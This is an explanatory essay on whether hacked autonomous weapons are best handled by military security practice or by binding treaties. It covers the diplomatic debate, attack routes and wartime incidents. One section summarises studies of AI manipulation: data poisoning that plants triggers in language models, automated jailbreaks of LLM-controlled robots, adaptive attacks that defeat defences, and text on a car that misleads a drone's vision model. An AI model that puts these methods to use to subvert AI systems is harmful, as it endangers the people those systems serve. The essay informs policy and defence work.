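# Hacking Risk to Autonomous Weapons: Military Security Practice or Binding Treaties

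## What is the dispute about hacked autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Software selects the targets, and a hacker may find a way to change what that software does. Governments, humanitarian organisations and researchers disagree about how to deal with that danger. Some would leave it to the armed forces that own the weapons, which have their own reasons to keep intruders out, while others want a treaty.

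Suppose an army has two hundred armed drones. Before a mission, its officers load a target list that describes two models of tank and one type of mobile radar. The drones search an area and attack anything that matches a description. One morning, a technician comparing files finds a fourth description, of a common make of civilian truck, that nobody in the army wrote. The technician cannot tell who added it, when, or whether the drones already in the air carry it. The army will certainly want to prevent such tampering, and the dispute is over whether that motive is enough to protect the truck drivers as well as the army.

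### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to the usual one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes weapons that, once activated, "can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention" ("engage" means attack). Diplomats have spent a lot of time debating the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that perform all three functions, because they fear that a looser one would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among those who reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

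People still build such a weapon, launch it and decide what it may attack. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is the UN body that drafts text on these weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, states that a weapon stays in the category even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attack's planners have picked out themselves, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that selects targets within a class stays in the category. The chair added that the test is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The drones in the example therefore qualify, but a drone that could only fly to listed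 coordinates would not.

A weapon that steers itself does not necessarily choose its own target. RSIS's *International regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2026 commentary, cites the American LUCAS as an example of the problem. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that the United States used against Iran in February 2026, and it navigates autonomously towards a target. Autonomous navigation leaves open who chose the target, which the definition depends on.

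A person controls a remotely piloted drone over a radio or satellite link, watching its video and deciding on each attack. An intruder who wants to misuse the drone generally has to seize or imitate that link, and the pilot may notice. An autonomous weapon can fly without a link, which gives an intruder one less way in but also gives the owner one less way to see that something is wrong. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Kerstin Vignard asks how operators who have lost communications with a weapon would know that nobody had compromised it.

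Vignard calls artificial intelligence that only advises commanders "autonomy at rest", in contrast to the "autonomy in motion" of a weapon, and gives the example of Project Maven, a US military programme in which software picks out objects of interest in images. An intruder could corrupt such a system by much the same methods, and the wrong people could die as a result, but only if an officer accepted the advice. How much protection this gives depends on whether the officer has the time, and any reason, to doubt the advice.

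### What compromise means, and whom it hurts

"Hacking" and "compromise" here both mean any unauthorised influence over a weapon's software, data, links or sensors. The person who added trucks to the target list compromised the drones. Someone who broadcast a false navigation signal, or painted a pattern on a roof that the drones' software misread, would also compromise them, without breaking into a computer. A drone that attacks a truck because its programmers made a mistake has malfunctioned and has not been compromised, but the wreckage looks the same. Vignard expects that after one serious incident an armed force might ground a whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack.

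What a hacked weapon does matters more to the dispute than how the intruder got in. In the simplest case, the hack disables the weapon, so drones fail to start or fall out of the sky. Most of the harm then falls on the weapon's owner, possibly at the worst moment of a war, so an army has good reason to prevent such hacks even without a treaty. But if the weapon was guarding a city against missiles, the hack can also harm the city's residents.

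A diverted weapon still flies, but away from its target or to the wrong place. The owner's attack fails, and people where the weapon ends up may be injured or killed.

A hacked weapon can also be turned on others, as in the case of the trucks. In Vignard's scenario, an enemy redirects an autonomous weapon against critical infrastructure, civilians, the force that deployed it or that force's allies. These victims do not all matter equally to the weapon's owner. An army whose drones attack its own soldiers has every reason to prevent a repeat, while an army whose drones kill foreign civilians bears only part of the harm, through blame, diplomatic trouble and perhaps retaliation. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, an essay first published in *Wired*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik counts operators, armies and civilians among those at risk and thinks armed conflict is a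 possible, if far-fetched, consequence.

In the remaining outcome, someone copies the weapon's software and studies it, either to find weaknesses for later use or to build something similar. This is easy to overlook because the weapon keeps working perfectly, and the owner may never find out. Anyone can reproduce software at almost no cost, as Vignard points out, so a single theft can equip many people. A precedent from outside the weapons field is EternalBlue, a government agency's tool for breaking into computers. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole and leaked it, and in 2017 criminals built it into the WannaCry ransomware, whose victims mostly had nothing to do with the agency.

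The claim that owners have the most to lose is almost self-evident when a weapon is disabled, but much weaker when software is stolen or the victims are foreigners. Either side of the dispute can look obviously right if you consider only the case that favors it. Vignard also notes that a flaw in one weapon's software may exist in every weapon of the same class, so the army in the example should assume that it has two hundred altered drones until it can show otherwise.

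### The two positions

One side holds that armed forces will manage the risk because they suffer most when their weapons are compromised. An army that buys drones the enemy can commandeer may have them used against it. On this view, the army that accepts the extra vulnerability of autonomy also bears the harm, so the vulnerability is not what economists call an externality, a harm such as pollution that falls on others and is therefore left out of the decision. The remedy is then security practice, meaning what a military does on its own to keep its weapons from being compromised, including design rules, testing, access control and monitoring. Olejnik recommends that armed forces and governments set up a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, possibly sharing the results with allies, and that they keep weapons off public networks. Olejnik does not discuss a treaty, and so supports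 security practice without claiming that it is sufficient.

The other side agrees that armies don't want their weapons hacked but doubts that this will make them do enough to prevent it. It argues that rivals rush weapons into service, that some of the harm falls on people who had no say, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from learning whether anyone did the security work. It concludes that states need common rules, a way to check that others follow them, and limits on which weapons anyone may field. Those limits need to be in place before autonomous weapons are widely deployed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, argued in June 2026 that the risks to civilians and global security will be "far harder to contain" after that point.

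Few people on either side base their position on hacking. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a "legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported. The danger they named was machines autonomously targeting humans. A ban that kept some weapons out of service would also keep anyone from hacking them, but only as a side effect. Russia and the United States, which oppose such an instrument, say that existing law suffices, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Their argument is about the laws of war in general and should not be taken as a considered judgement that armies will secure their software.

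### What makes a rule binding

International law has no legislature, so a state takes on a treaty's legal duties by agreeing to them, normally by joining the treaty or a protocol, which is a further agreement attached to an existing treaty. If the state then breaches those duties, other states may demand that it stop and make up for the damage. Custom, the settled practice that states accept as law, can also bind states, but it forms slowly and they disagree about what it contains. Bruun and colleagues contrast a legally binding protocol with a "politically binding agreement", a public promise that creates no legal duty.

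Strong wording does not make a promise legally binding. In September 2026 Türkiye accepted paragraphs in the expert group's report that say what states "must" do, but stated for the record that these reflected only obligations each state already had. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on protecting civilians. It also opposed any legally binding instrument and any reading of the report that would require states to share source code.

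A treaty can be legally binding without providing a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members, but Vignard recalls that states tried and failed to negotiate a verification mechanism for it. People who call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons are often asking for both legal obligations and verification, and they could get the first without the second.

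The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty dating from 1981 with 128 states parties. The parent text sets out general terms, and five protocols deal with particular weapons, one of them banning lasers designed to blind. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol, and in 2023 a group of states that included Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone proposed a draft of one. The CCW's members began informal talks on the subject in 2014, and an expert group has led the work since 2017. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

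The CCW decides by consensus, so one state's objection can block a text that 127 others want. States also weaken texts in advance to avoid objections. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes delegates replacing one word after another through a night of talks at the November 2026 Review Conference. The conference ended with no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

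The consensus rule does have the advantage of keeping the states with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations, and any duty they accepted would cover weapons that a treaty without them would not. States could instead use the UN General Assembly, which can act without consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. A treaty made either way would still bind only the states that chose to join it.

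### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the risk is serious, whether the weapons' owners will manage it, and whether a treaty would do better. An answer to one settles less about the others than people tend to assume. For example, someone who thinks the danger is serious may still trust armies to deal with it, because it gravely threatens the armies themselves. A person can also think armies are careless but a treaty would be useless, because they believe no inspector could tell a secure weapon from an insecure one.

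Vignard takes the risk very seriously, arguing that everything that runs on software is open to attack and that hardening a weapon will probably never make it invulnerable. But Vignard is pessimistic about the usual tools of arms control. Telling whether a piece of code is "militarized" might be "near impossible", and Vignard finds it hard to imagine states or companies letting inspectors read their code. Olejnik is just as sure that weapons contain serious vulnerabilities, but can mostly only hope that armed forces are dealing with them, since they rarely disclose what they find.

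The three questions also require different evidence. Engineers can test whether a weapon is open to attack. To judge whether armed forces will secure their weapons, researchers need a record of what those forces have done when nobody compelled them, and much of that record is secret. The treaty question requires comparing a treaty with military practice, because a flawed treaty might still improve on flawed practice, but poor security practice alone does not show that a treaty would help.

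Most authors treat hacking as one part of a wider debate about human control, accountability and the protection of civilians. In 2016 the CCW's members agreed that the risks cyber operations pose in relation to these weapons deserved further consideration, and a discussion paper for the expert group's first session in 2017 included the question of whether anyone could make autonomous machines "foolproof against hacking". The draft of December 2025 does not mention hacking or cybersecurity, though several of its provisions on testing, bias in data sets and switching a weapon off in time would limit the damage from a compromised weapon.

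Part of the reason may be institutional. Vignard observed in 2017 that the UN discussed autonomous weapons and cyber security in separate forums with almost no overlap, and that foreign ministries usually sent people from different departments to each. Writers on weapon security also seldom single out autonomy. Olejnik's examples, for instance, are a bomber, a guided missile, a missile warning system and a tactical radio.

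## How can an autonomous weapon be compromised?

An attacker needs a weakness in the weapon and a way to reach it. Olejnik expects access to be the harder part, because military systems are mostly on closed networks and use technology that few outsiders know. But programmers, suppliers, depot staff and soldiers handle a weapon for years before anyone launches it, and an attacker can try to get in through any of them. Many people could have put the unexplained truck in the army's target list, at many different times.

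### From design to capture

The people who write a weapon's software are the first who could compromise it. A spy or disloyal employee could copy the design or leave a hidden way in (a backdoor) for later use. More often, programmers create weaknesses by accident. A classic mistake is to set aside too little memory for incoming data, so that the excess spills into places where the computer may treat it as instructions. To exploit such a bug, an attacker must find it and be able to feed data to the program, so the risk depends partly on who can see the code and how many kinds of input the weapon accepts.

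Engineers train a modern target-recognition model by showing it thousands of labelled images until it can tell tanks from trucks. Someone who alters the images or labels can change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. A crude attack makes the model worse at everything, which testing would probably reveal, but a more skilful one leaves it working normally until a particular mark appears in view. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant this kind of trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a language model is not a target recogniser, but the result gives less reason to expect that a huge data set will make a few poisoned examples harmless.

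The attacker still has to get material into the right data set, and later training may undo the effect. Military imagery is harder to reach than the public web, but many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

Bought-in components carry a similar risk. Vignard describes armed forces adopting civilian technology and adding military-grade security afterwards, so that any commercial chip or piece of code may contain an accidental flaw or a deliberate backdoor. A supply-chain attack could make a weapon fail on command or give away its position. The main limit on such attacks is that a supplier often does not know which weapon a part will end up in. There is little public evidence of them. Olejnik cites a US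 Defense Science Board task force that mentioned possible unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons by this route but did not confirm any.

A weapon keeps receiving files after delivery, such as maps, target lists, model updates and bug fixes. A malicious update is attractive to an attacker because the owner installs it, often on every unit. The main obstacle is the digital signature, a mathematical check that a file came from the holder of a secret key. An attacker has to steal the key, break the mathematics behind the signature or corrupt the file before it is signed. If the truck entry came from an officer's planning computer, it would have been in the file before signing, so the signature would be valid.

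If the weapon has a command link, an enemy can jam the link, listen to it or imitate it. Jamming needs only a strong enough transmitter close enough to the weapon, and a jammed drone usually crashes, circles or flies home. An enemy who imitates the link could falsely recall the weapon or give it a new target, but first has to get past the encryption.

Satellite navigation is easier to disturb because the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming leaves the weapon without a reliable position, and spoofing gives it a wrong one. A weapon that flies to fixed coordinates then hits the wrong place, while one that looks for targets searches the wrong area and may well find something there that matches its target list. Encrypted military signals make spoofing harder, and the weapon can also check its position using motion sensors or cameras that compare the ground with a map.

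An attacker can deceive a weapon's sensors by altering the scene in front of it, without access to the weapon itself. Armies have long used decoys. Adversarial inputs are a newer version that exploits the errors of a machine-learning model instead of a human's. Vignard gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a different sign, although a person would see nothing odd. The same method could hide a tank or make the model classify a bus as one. It works best when the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on, and distance, dust and viewing angle can make it fail.

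An enemy can get that copy by capturing a weapon. An intact drone may contain its software, its recognition model and perhaps its secret keys, which the enemy can study for as long as they like. Weapons that explode on impact leave less behind, but some of them fail to explode. Manufacturers can scramble the memory or have it erase itself, which slows the enemy down.

### Does it help to have no command link?

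Supporters of autonomy say that a weapon that needs no orders in flight is harder to hijack. According to *on ai weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remote-controlled robots are "probably easier to hack" because they depend on another channel for their orders. Some critics of autonomy accept this point, including the philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015). In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, he argues that nobody should deploy these weapons, but grants that one with no channel for incoming communications would be difficult or impossible to hijack, however many bugs it contained.

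Klincewicz adds that a weapon with no communications link in flight would resemble an artillery shell that picks its own target. Its owner could not recall it or warn it that refugees had entered the area, so it would suit only stable and predictable battlefields, such as open desert or sea. Most commanders will want weapons they can use in more conditions, so many autonomous weapons will probably keep a link but use it less, which reduces the security benefit. Cutting the link in flight also doesn't prevent attacks through the supplier, the training data, the update before launch, the navigation signal or a pattern placed on a roof to fool the weapon's sensors.

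Autonomy also adds vulnerabilities. An attacker can compromise a target-recognition model through its training data or the engineers who build it, and a remotely piloted drone doesn't need such a model. Decoys can fool a pilot too, but a pilot who has been watching a road for an hour knows things about the scene that no single image contains. An attacker with a copy of the model can also test decoys on it in advance, which isn't possible with a pilot.

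An attack can also go unnoticed for longer when no pilot is watching. Vignard raises this concern about weapons deployed for long periods, especially without contact, because an enemy can look for weaknesses undetected and the owner may be unable to repair, recall or shut down a weapon once someone finds a flaw. Vignard notes that even a widely used internet security program had a bug, Heartbleed, that went undiscovered on many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

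Operators may not recognise an attack on an autonomous weapon. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that experts called it "non-human", and it turned out to be a good one. Vignard argues that operators who get used to such surprises lose one of the signs that might have alerted them to tampering. Innocent failures also make tampering harder to spot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

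The claim holds for hijacking in flight but not for exposure in general. An autonomous drone is probably safer than a remotely piloted one against an enemy that relies mainly on jamming. It is probably not safer against a patient intelligence service with a source at the supplier, and its owner is likely to discover the compromise later.

### Klincewicz's argument from complexity

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and stop those that failed. The promise is that a weapon with a governor, unlike a soldier, would never kill out of anger, fear or exhaustion. Klincewicz asks what the governor would need to be able to do.

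The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a robot that must fetch a battery from a room containing a bomb. The first version pulls out the wagon carrying the battery and blows up, because the bomb is on the wagon too. A second version works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third version can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it spends all its time identifying the irrelevant ones.

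The frame problem in philosophy is how to consider what matters in a situation without first considering everything. This is a serious problem for a weapon deciding whether to fire at a convoy near a hospital. The weapon also has to connect its internal symbols to the world, so that "civilian" picks out actual civilians even where fighters dress like them.

Klincewicz assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will solve both problems. The solution will be enormously complex, and more complex programs contain more bugs, some of which let an outsider take control. A weapon able to obey the law would therefore be unusually easy to hack. Klincewicz sees this conflict between capability and security in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for both systems robust enough to avoid unintended attacks and protection against tampering. Klincewicz thinks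 firewalls and better procedures would not hold off professional military hackers.

Good evidence links complexity to bugs, but the link between bugs and hijacking is weaker because a bug matters only if an attacker can reach it, as Klincewicz's remark about closing off communications implies. Klincewicz also says that third parties are more likely to hijack autonomous weapons than any other military system, but does not compare them with, for example, fighter aircraft, which also run on a great deal of code. In a note, Klincewicz assumes that hacked weapons would do more harm than undisciplined soldiers and leaves a proper estimate of the risks to others, although the conclusion that nobody should ever deploy these weapons depends on that estimate.

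Klincewicz does not explicitly consider machine learning, which changes the argument but doesn't defeat it. Much of a learned model's complexity is in millions of numbers, and the program that runs them can be fairly short, so there may be fewer places for conventional bugs. But engineers can't tell from the numbers how the model will respond to an unusual image, so the complexity makes the weapon easier to deceive, though not necessarily easier to break into. An army may also skip the hard problem and field a drone that only matches shapes against a list. Such a drone might be more secure than Arkin's, but much more dangerous to civilians such as truck drivers, whose vehicles it could mistake for targets.

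### Would a reasoning weapon refuse strange orders?

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, replied to the hacking worry on the same forum, soon after Elon Musk and over a hundred experts called for a UN ban in August 2017. He argued that a machine that reasons as well as the soldier it replaced, and understands military rules and its own duties, would probably be just as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders. He thinks people are wrong to picture the weapons of the far future as calculators whose buttons anyone can press.

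Language models can discuss rules and duties fluently and refuse many harmful requests, so robots that run on them allow a partial test of whether these abilities protect a machine from manipulation. In late 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania attacked three such robots, including a four-legged one already on sale, with a program that automatically reworded requests until the robot complied. They reported a success rate of 100 percent. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against manipulation of language models. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

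A third experiment, also from 2025, is closer to the case of a weapon. Luis Burbano and colleagues put written words in view of machines that use models able to interpret images. In their test of a drone's tracking software, words on an ordinary car made the software identify it as a police car in up to about 95 percent of attempts, without anyone sending the drone a command.

None of these machines was a weapon, and a military system would accept instructions from far fewer people. Bogosian was also writing about machines whose general reasoning matches that of people, and these may not have reached that level. Still, the experiments show that models gained considerable reasoning ability without also gaining reliable resistance to manipulation. An army that wanted that resistance would have to build and test it separately.

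Even a weapon that rejected every false order would remain vulnerable, because many attacks don't involve orders. If an attacker has altered the target list, the navigation signal or the model itself, the weapon can reason correctly from false information and still strike the wrong target, as a careful gunner with a false map would. A weapon that can refuse suspicious orders can also refuse genuine ones, and a last-moment order to break off an attack may look very suspicious.

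For the near future, Bogosian relies on a different, stronger argument that does not require the weapon to think. Someone who replaced the coordinates in an ordinary guided bomb could already kill many civilians, yet this rarely happens because military equipment is well hardened and difficult to get at. Olejnik makes the same point about access.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The average number of weapons lost may not show whether an army faces a nuisance or a disaster. Suppose an army owns 1,000 autonomous drones, each with a 1 percent chance of being compromised during a war, independently of the others. The army should expect to lose about 10. It might lose 5 or 16, but the chance of losing 25 or more is below one in 10,000, and the chance of losing them all is negligible.

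Now suppose that all 1,000 drones share a single flaw, and an enemy has a 1 percent chance of finding and exploiting it. The average loss is still 10 drones, but the army has a 99 percent chance of losing none and a 1 percent chance of losing all 1,000, perhaps within the same hour. A planner who looks only at the average would rate the two fleets as equally safe.

If two suppliers each provide 500 drones, and each supplier's drones have a separate flaw with the same 1 percent chance of being exploited, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least half of it rises from 1 percent to almost 2 percent. Vignard writes that varied software limits the damage from any one flaw but makes it harder for weapons to work together.

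Real fleets lie somewhere in between, and the 1 percent would not stay fixed, because an enemy will spend far more to find a flaw that exposes 1,000 weapons than a flaw that exposes only one. The enemy also has to reach each unit, which is difficult if the units are out of contact and easy if they all take the same update. However, the owner can repair the whole fleet with one correction if somebody discovers the flaw in time.

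In September 2025, for example, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several models of civilian walking robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The robots shared built-in secret keys, and one infected robot could infect others within wireless range.

### What has happened in war

The best-documented case, which is also the mildest, involved Predator drones over Iraq. In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants had used cheap commercial software to record the drones' video. American forces had found the recordings on captured laptops, and officials confirmed the problem. Klincewicz calls this hacking, and in the broad sense it was, but the drones sent unencrypted video and the militants only watched it. Officials said they had seen no sign of anyone taking control of a drone.

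The most disputed case is the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that Iran displayed on television, largely intact, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications link and fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 a University of Texas team under Todd Humphreys misled a small civilian drone with false signals. This makes the Iranian account more plausible but does not prove it, because military receivers can use encrypted signals. Klincewicz concluded in 2015 that no one knows what happened. The capture is certain, however, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of the RQ-170.

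Jamming is routine in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they attributed much of this to Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine also spoofs the navigation of Russia's Shahed attack drones. Its air force publishes counts of drones that disappeared from radar without reaching a target, and observers have tracked some of them into Belarus. These counts come from one side in the war and include decoys, but independent sightings leave little doubt that some drones went astray. The standard Shahed flies to coordinates set before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

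Evidence of tampering with software is patchier. In July 2025 the Russian group behind a modified control program for Chinese consumer drones, popular with Russian troops, said that intruders had broken into the servers that distribute the program and disabled the terminals that install it. The group thought the program itself was probably clean. It had little reason to invent the attack, but it did have reason to play down the damage. A few months earlier, *Forbes* had reported a claim, made in a video on Russian social media, that captured Ukrainian drones carried malicious software that could damage the equipment of Russians who tried to reuse them, or let Ukraine take the drones back. This is weak evidence because it is one side's claim about the other.

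There are also stories of units seizing an enemy's small drone in flight and flying it themselves. This is technically possible if the drone's control link is poorly protected, but the stories mostly come from the units involved, and outsiders can seldom check them.

Of these seven cases or kinds of case, three involve jamming or deception, if Iran's account of the RQ-170 is correct. One is eavesdropping, and one is a break-in at a distributor. Only the remaining two, the malicious software and the seizures in flight, would give an enemy control of a drone, and they have the weakest evidence. In none of the seven did an intruder turn an autonomous weapon against new targets, but few fully autonomous weapons have been in service long enough to be attacked. The public record probably also makes control look rarer than it is, because people can see a drone crash, while anyone who has learned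 to take over an enemy's weapons will want to keep it secret.

### AI-assisted attack in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combine cheap AI models with software that lets the models carry out an intrusion step by step. Much of this software was first made for red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to the NCSC, the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness, but they work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

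The number of known flaws also grew. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that long-tolerated vulnerabilities could now be found and exploited on a scale "once unimaginable", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The project that maintains Linux, an operating system used in a vast range of machines, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

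These reports concern companies and public bodies, which are different sorts of targets from a drone in flight. A weapon is more exposed in the earlier stages of its life, because manufacturers, parts suppliers and the people who maintain civilian code all have computers on the internet. Unfamiliar technology will also protect weapons less than it used to if a cheap tool can search it continuously. The tools' mistakes can alert a defender only if the defender is monitoring the system under attack, so an enemy who has captured a drone can let the tools make as many mistakes as necessary.

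*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers and to remove several methods that the government has not approved.

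The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not say which algorithms it affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outside experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption in general (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Both statements can be true, and a weapon's owner needs to worry only about the algorithms the weapon uses.

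Cryptography protects a weapon by hiding what passes over the link and by proving that orders and updates are genuine. The second protection matters more for an autonomous weapon. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could send a false update to every unit that accepts it, so, as with a shared flaw, one attack could compromise many weapons. Armed forces keep some weapons for decades, far longer than anyone can be sure an algorithm will stay secure. The remedy is to design equipment so that its owner can replace its algorithms, which engineers call crypto-agility. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA was also urging this ahead of a 1 January 2027 deadline for its newer set of approved algorithms.

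Older weapons may not allow such a replacement, or each unit may have to go to a depot for it. The Record reported that Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws. An office can install such updates overnight, but a missile's owner must first check that the repair has not broken something else.

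## Why might armed forces secure these weapons without being required to?

Replacing the encryption in an old missile takes money and depot time that its owner could use for other things. People who would leave security to armed forces expect them to do the work anyway, because an army that neglects security may lose battles.

### Bogosian's argument

Bogosian makes the case in pieces, partly in his 2017 forum post and partly in a longer one that he wrote later. Put together, they form this argument:

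1. A hacked weapon hurts its owner first.
2. Armies adopt only weapons that work well enough in battle.
3. Armies can punish the commanders, buyers and manufacturers whose mistakes let a weapon fail.
4. So an army already weighs the risk of hacking when it chooses and uses its weapons, and it needs no outside rule to make it do so.

The hacker is most likely to be the enemy, so the army that owns the weapons would suffer first. He calls enemy hacking by far the largest hacking risk and expects armies to worry about it enough to secure their weapons without being required to. He accepts that autonomy will make armed forces easier to hack, but thinks they will suffer the consequences themselves. Even an enemy who made the drones attack civilians might do so to discredit the army that launched them, which would harm that army too. The argument is weaker for a criminal group or a third country,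 which might hijack the drones to attack somebody else.

He makes the point about adoption when discussing accidents, arguing that an army won't field a machine that can't tell its own soldiers' uniforms from the enemy's, and that a machine able to do this could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. The second claim is doubtful, because an army can give its own troops transponders or program its drones to avoid them, and civilians have no such protection. But the first claim is plausible, and the same reasoning extends to hacking, since an army that expects the enemy to commandeer a drone has little reason to buy it.

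What counts as "well enough" depends on the alternatives. He gives the example of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. It has killed two people in accidents. Four American ships that carried it lost 71 of their roughly 1,000 crew in attacks and collisions. Replacing their nine Phalanxes with eighteen manual guns would have put 36 more sailors on board, and at the same death rate two or three of them would have died. The calculation overstates the Phalanx's advantage, because he chose ships on which people had died, but it shows why a navy might reasonably accept a weapon with a known danger. Similarly, an army might accept a drone that the enemy can sometimes hack if the enemy jams the remotely piloted alternative even more often.

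Bogosian draws on his time in an artillery unit when he discusses punishment. When soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, he writes, the blame often falls on a commander who had poor procedures, and with an autonomous weapon it would fall on the engineer or programmer whose procedures were poor. The longer post adds that after a hack, an army could discipline the officer who sent the drones where the risk was too high, the maintenance crew that overlooked a defect, or the procurement team that never checked whether the drones met their requirements. He expects armies, for their own purposes, to work out who is responsible, as they already do with bad equipment and bad soldiers. He puts less trust in public outrage, which he considers fickle. To punish anyone for a hack, investigators would have to be able to tell it from a malfunction and trace it to someone's mistake.

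Bogosian extends his comparison with the guided bomb to fighter jets and power plants, which also run on electronics. He thinks hacking an autonomous weapon isn't necessarily worse than hacking one of these. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of hacking rules a weapon out, but it doesn't show that owners protect such machines well enough. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, although the grid's operators had good reason to keep them out. Unlike an autonomous weapon, a fighter jet has a pilot on board who may notice that something is wrong.

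### Similar views from other experts

Bogosian disclosed in 2017 that he had just started work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, but said this had not affected his opinions. People with other backgrounds have reached similar conclusions.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, used to oversee the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomy in weapons. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, he says that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". An unsafe or unreliable weapon by definition doesn't work well, and commanders and operators may die if theirs fails. Horowitz adds that armed forces tend to be conservative about weapons. He isn't very worried that an unreliable American drone swarm will cause chaos, though he allows that other militaries may be a concern.

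Horowitz mainly discusses reliability, which is easier to judge than security. An army can learn how often a drone misses by flying it a few hundred times. But a weakness that only a skilled enemy would find may never show up in those flights, so a drone can pass every ordinary test and still be easy to hack. An army that wants its weapons to work has a reason to look for such weaknesses, but it may not know how to find them.

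In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in Increment, the philosopher David Danks says modern Western militaries have "a pretty strong reason" not to use an autonomous weapon unless they really trust it, because the person who deployed it will be responsible if it goes wrong. He doesn't expect perfect security, since systems this complex will almost certainly have some weakness that an enemy can exploit. He thinks the aim should be to make the systems so hard to trick that it isn't worth the enemy's effort. He also warns that the enemy will try to press any off button built into the weapons, and he would rather have a person decide beforehand whether a mission should start.

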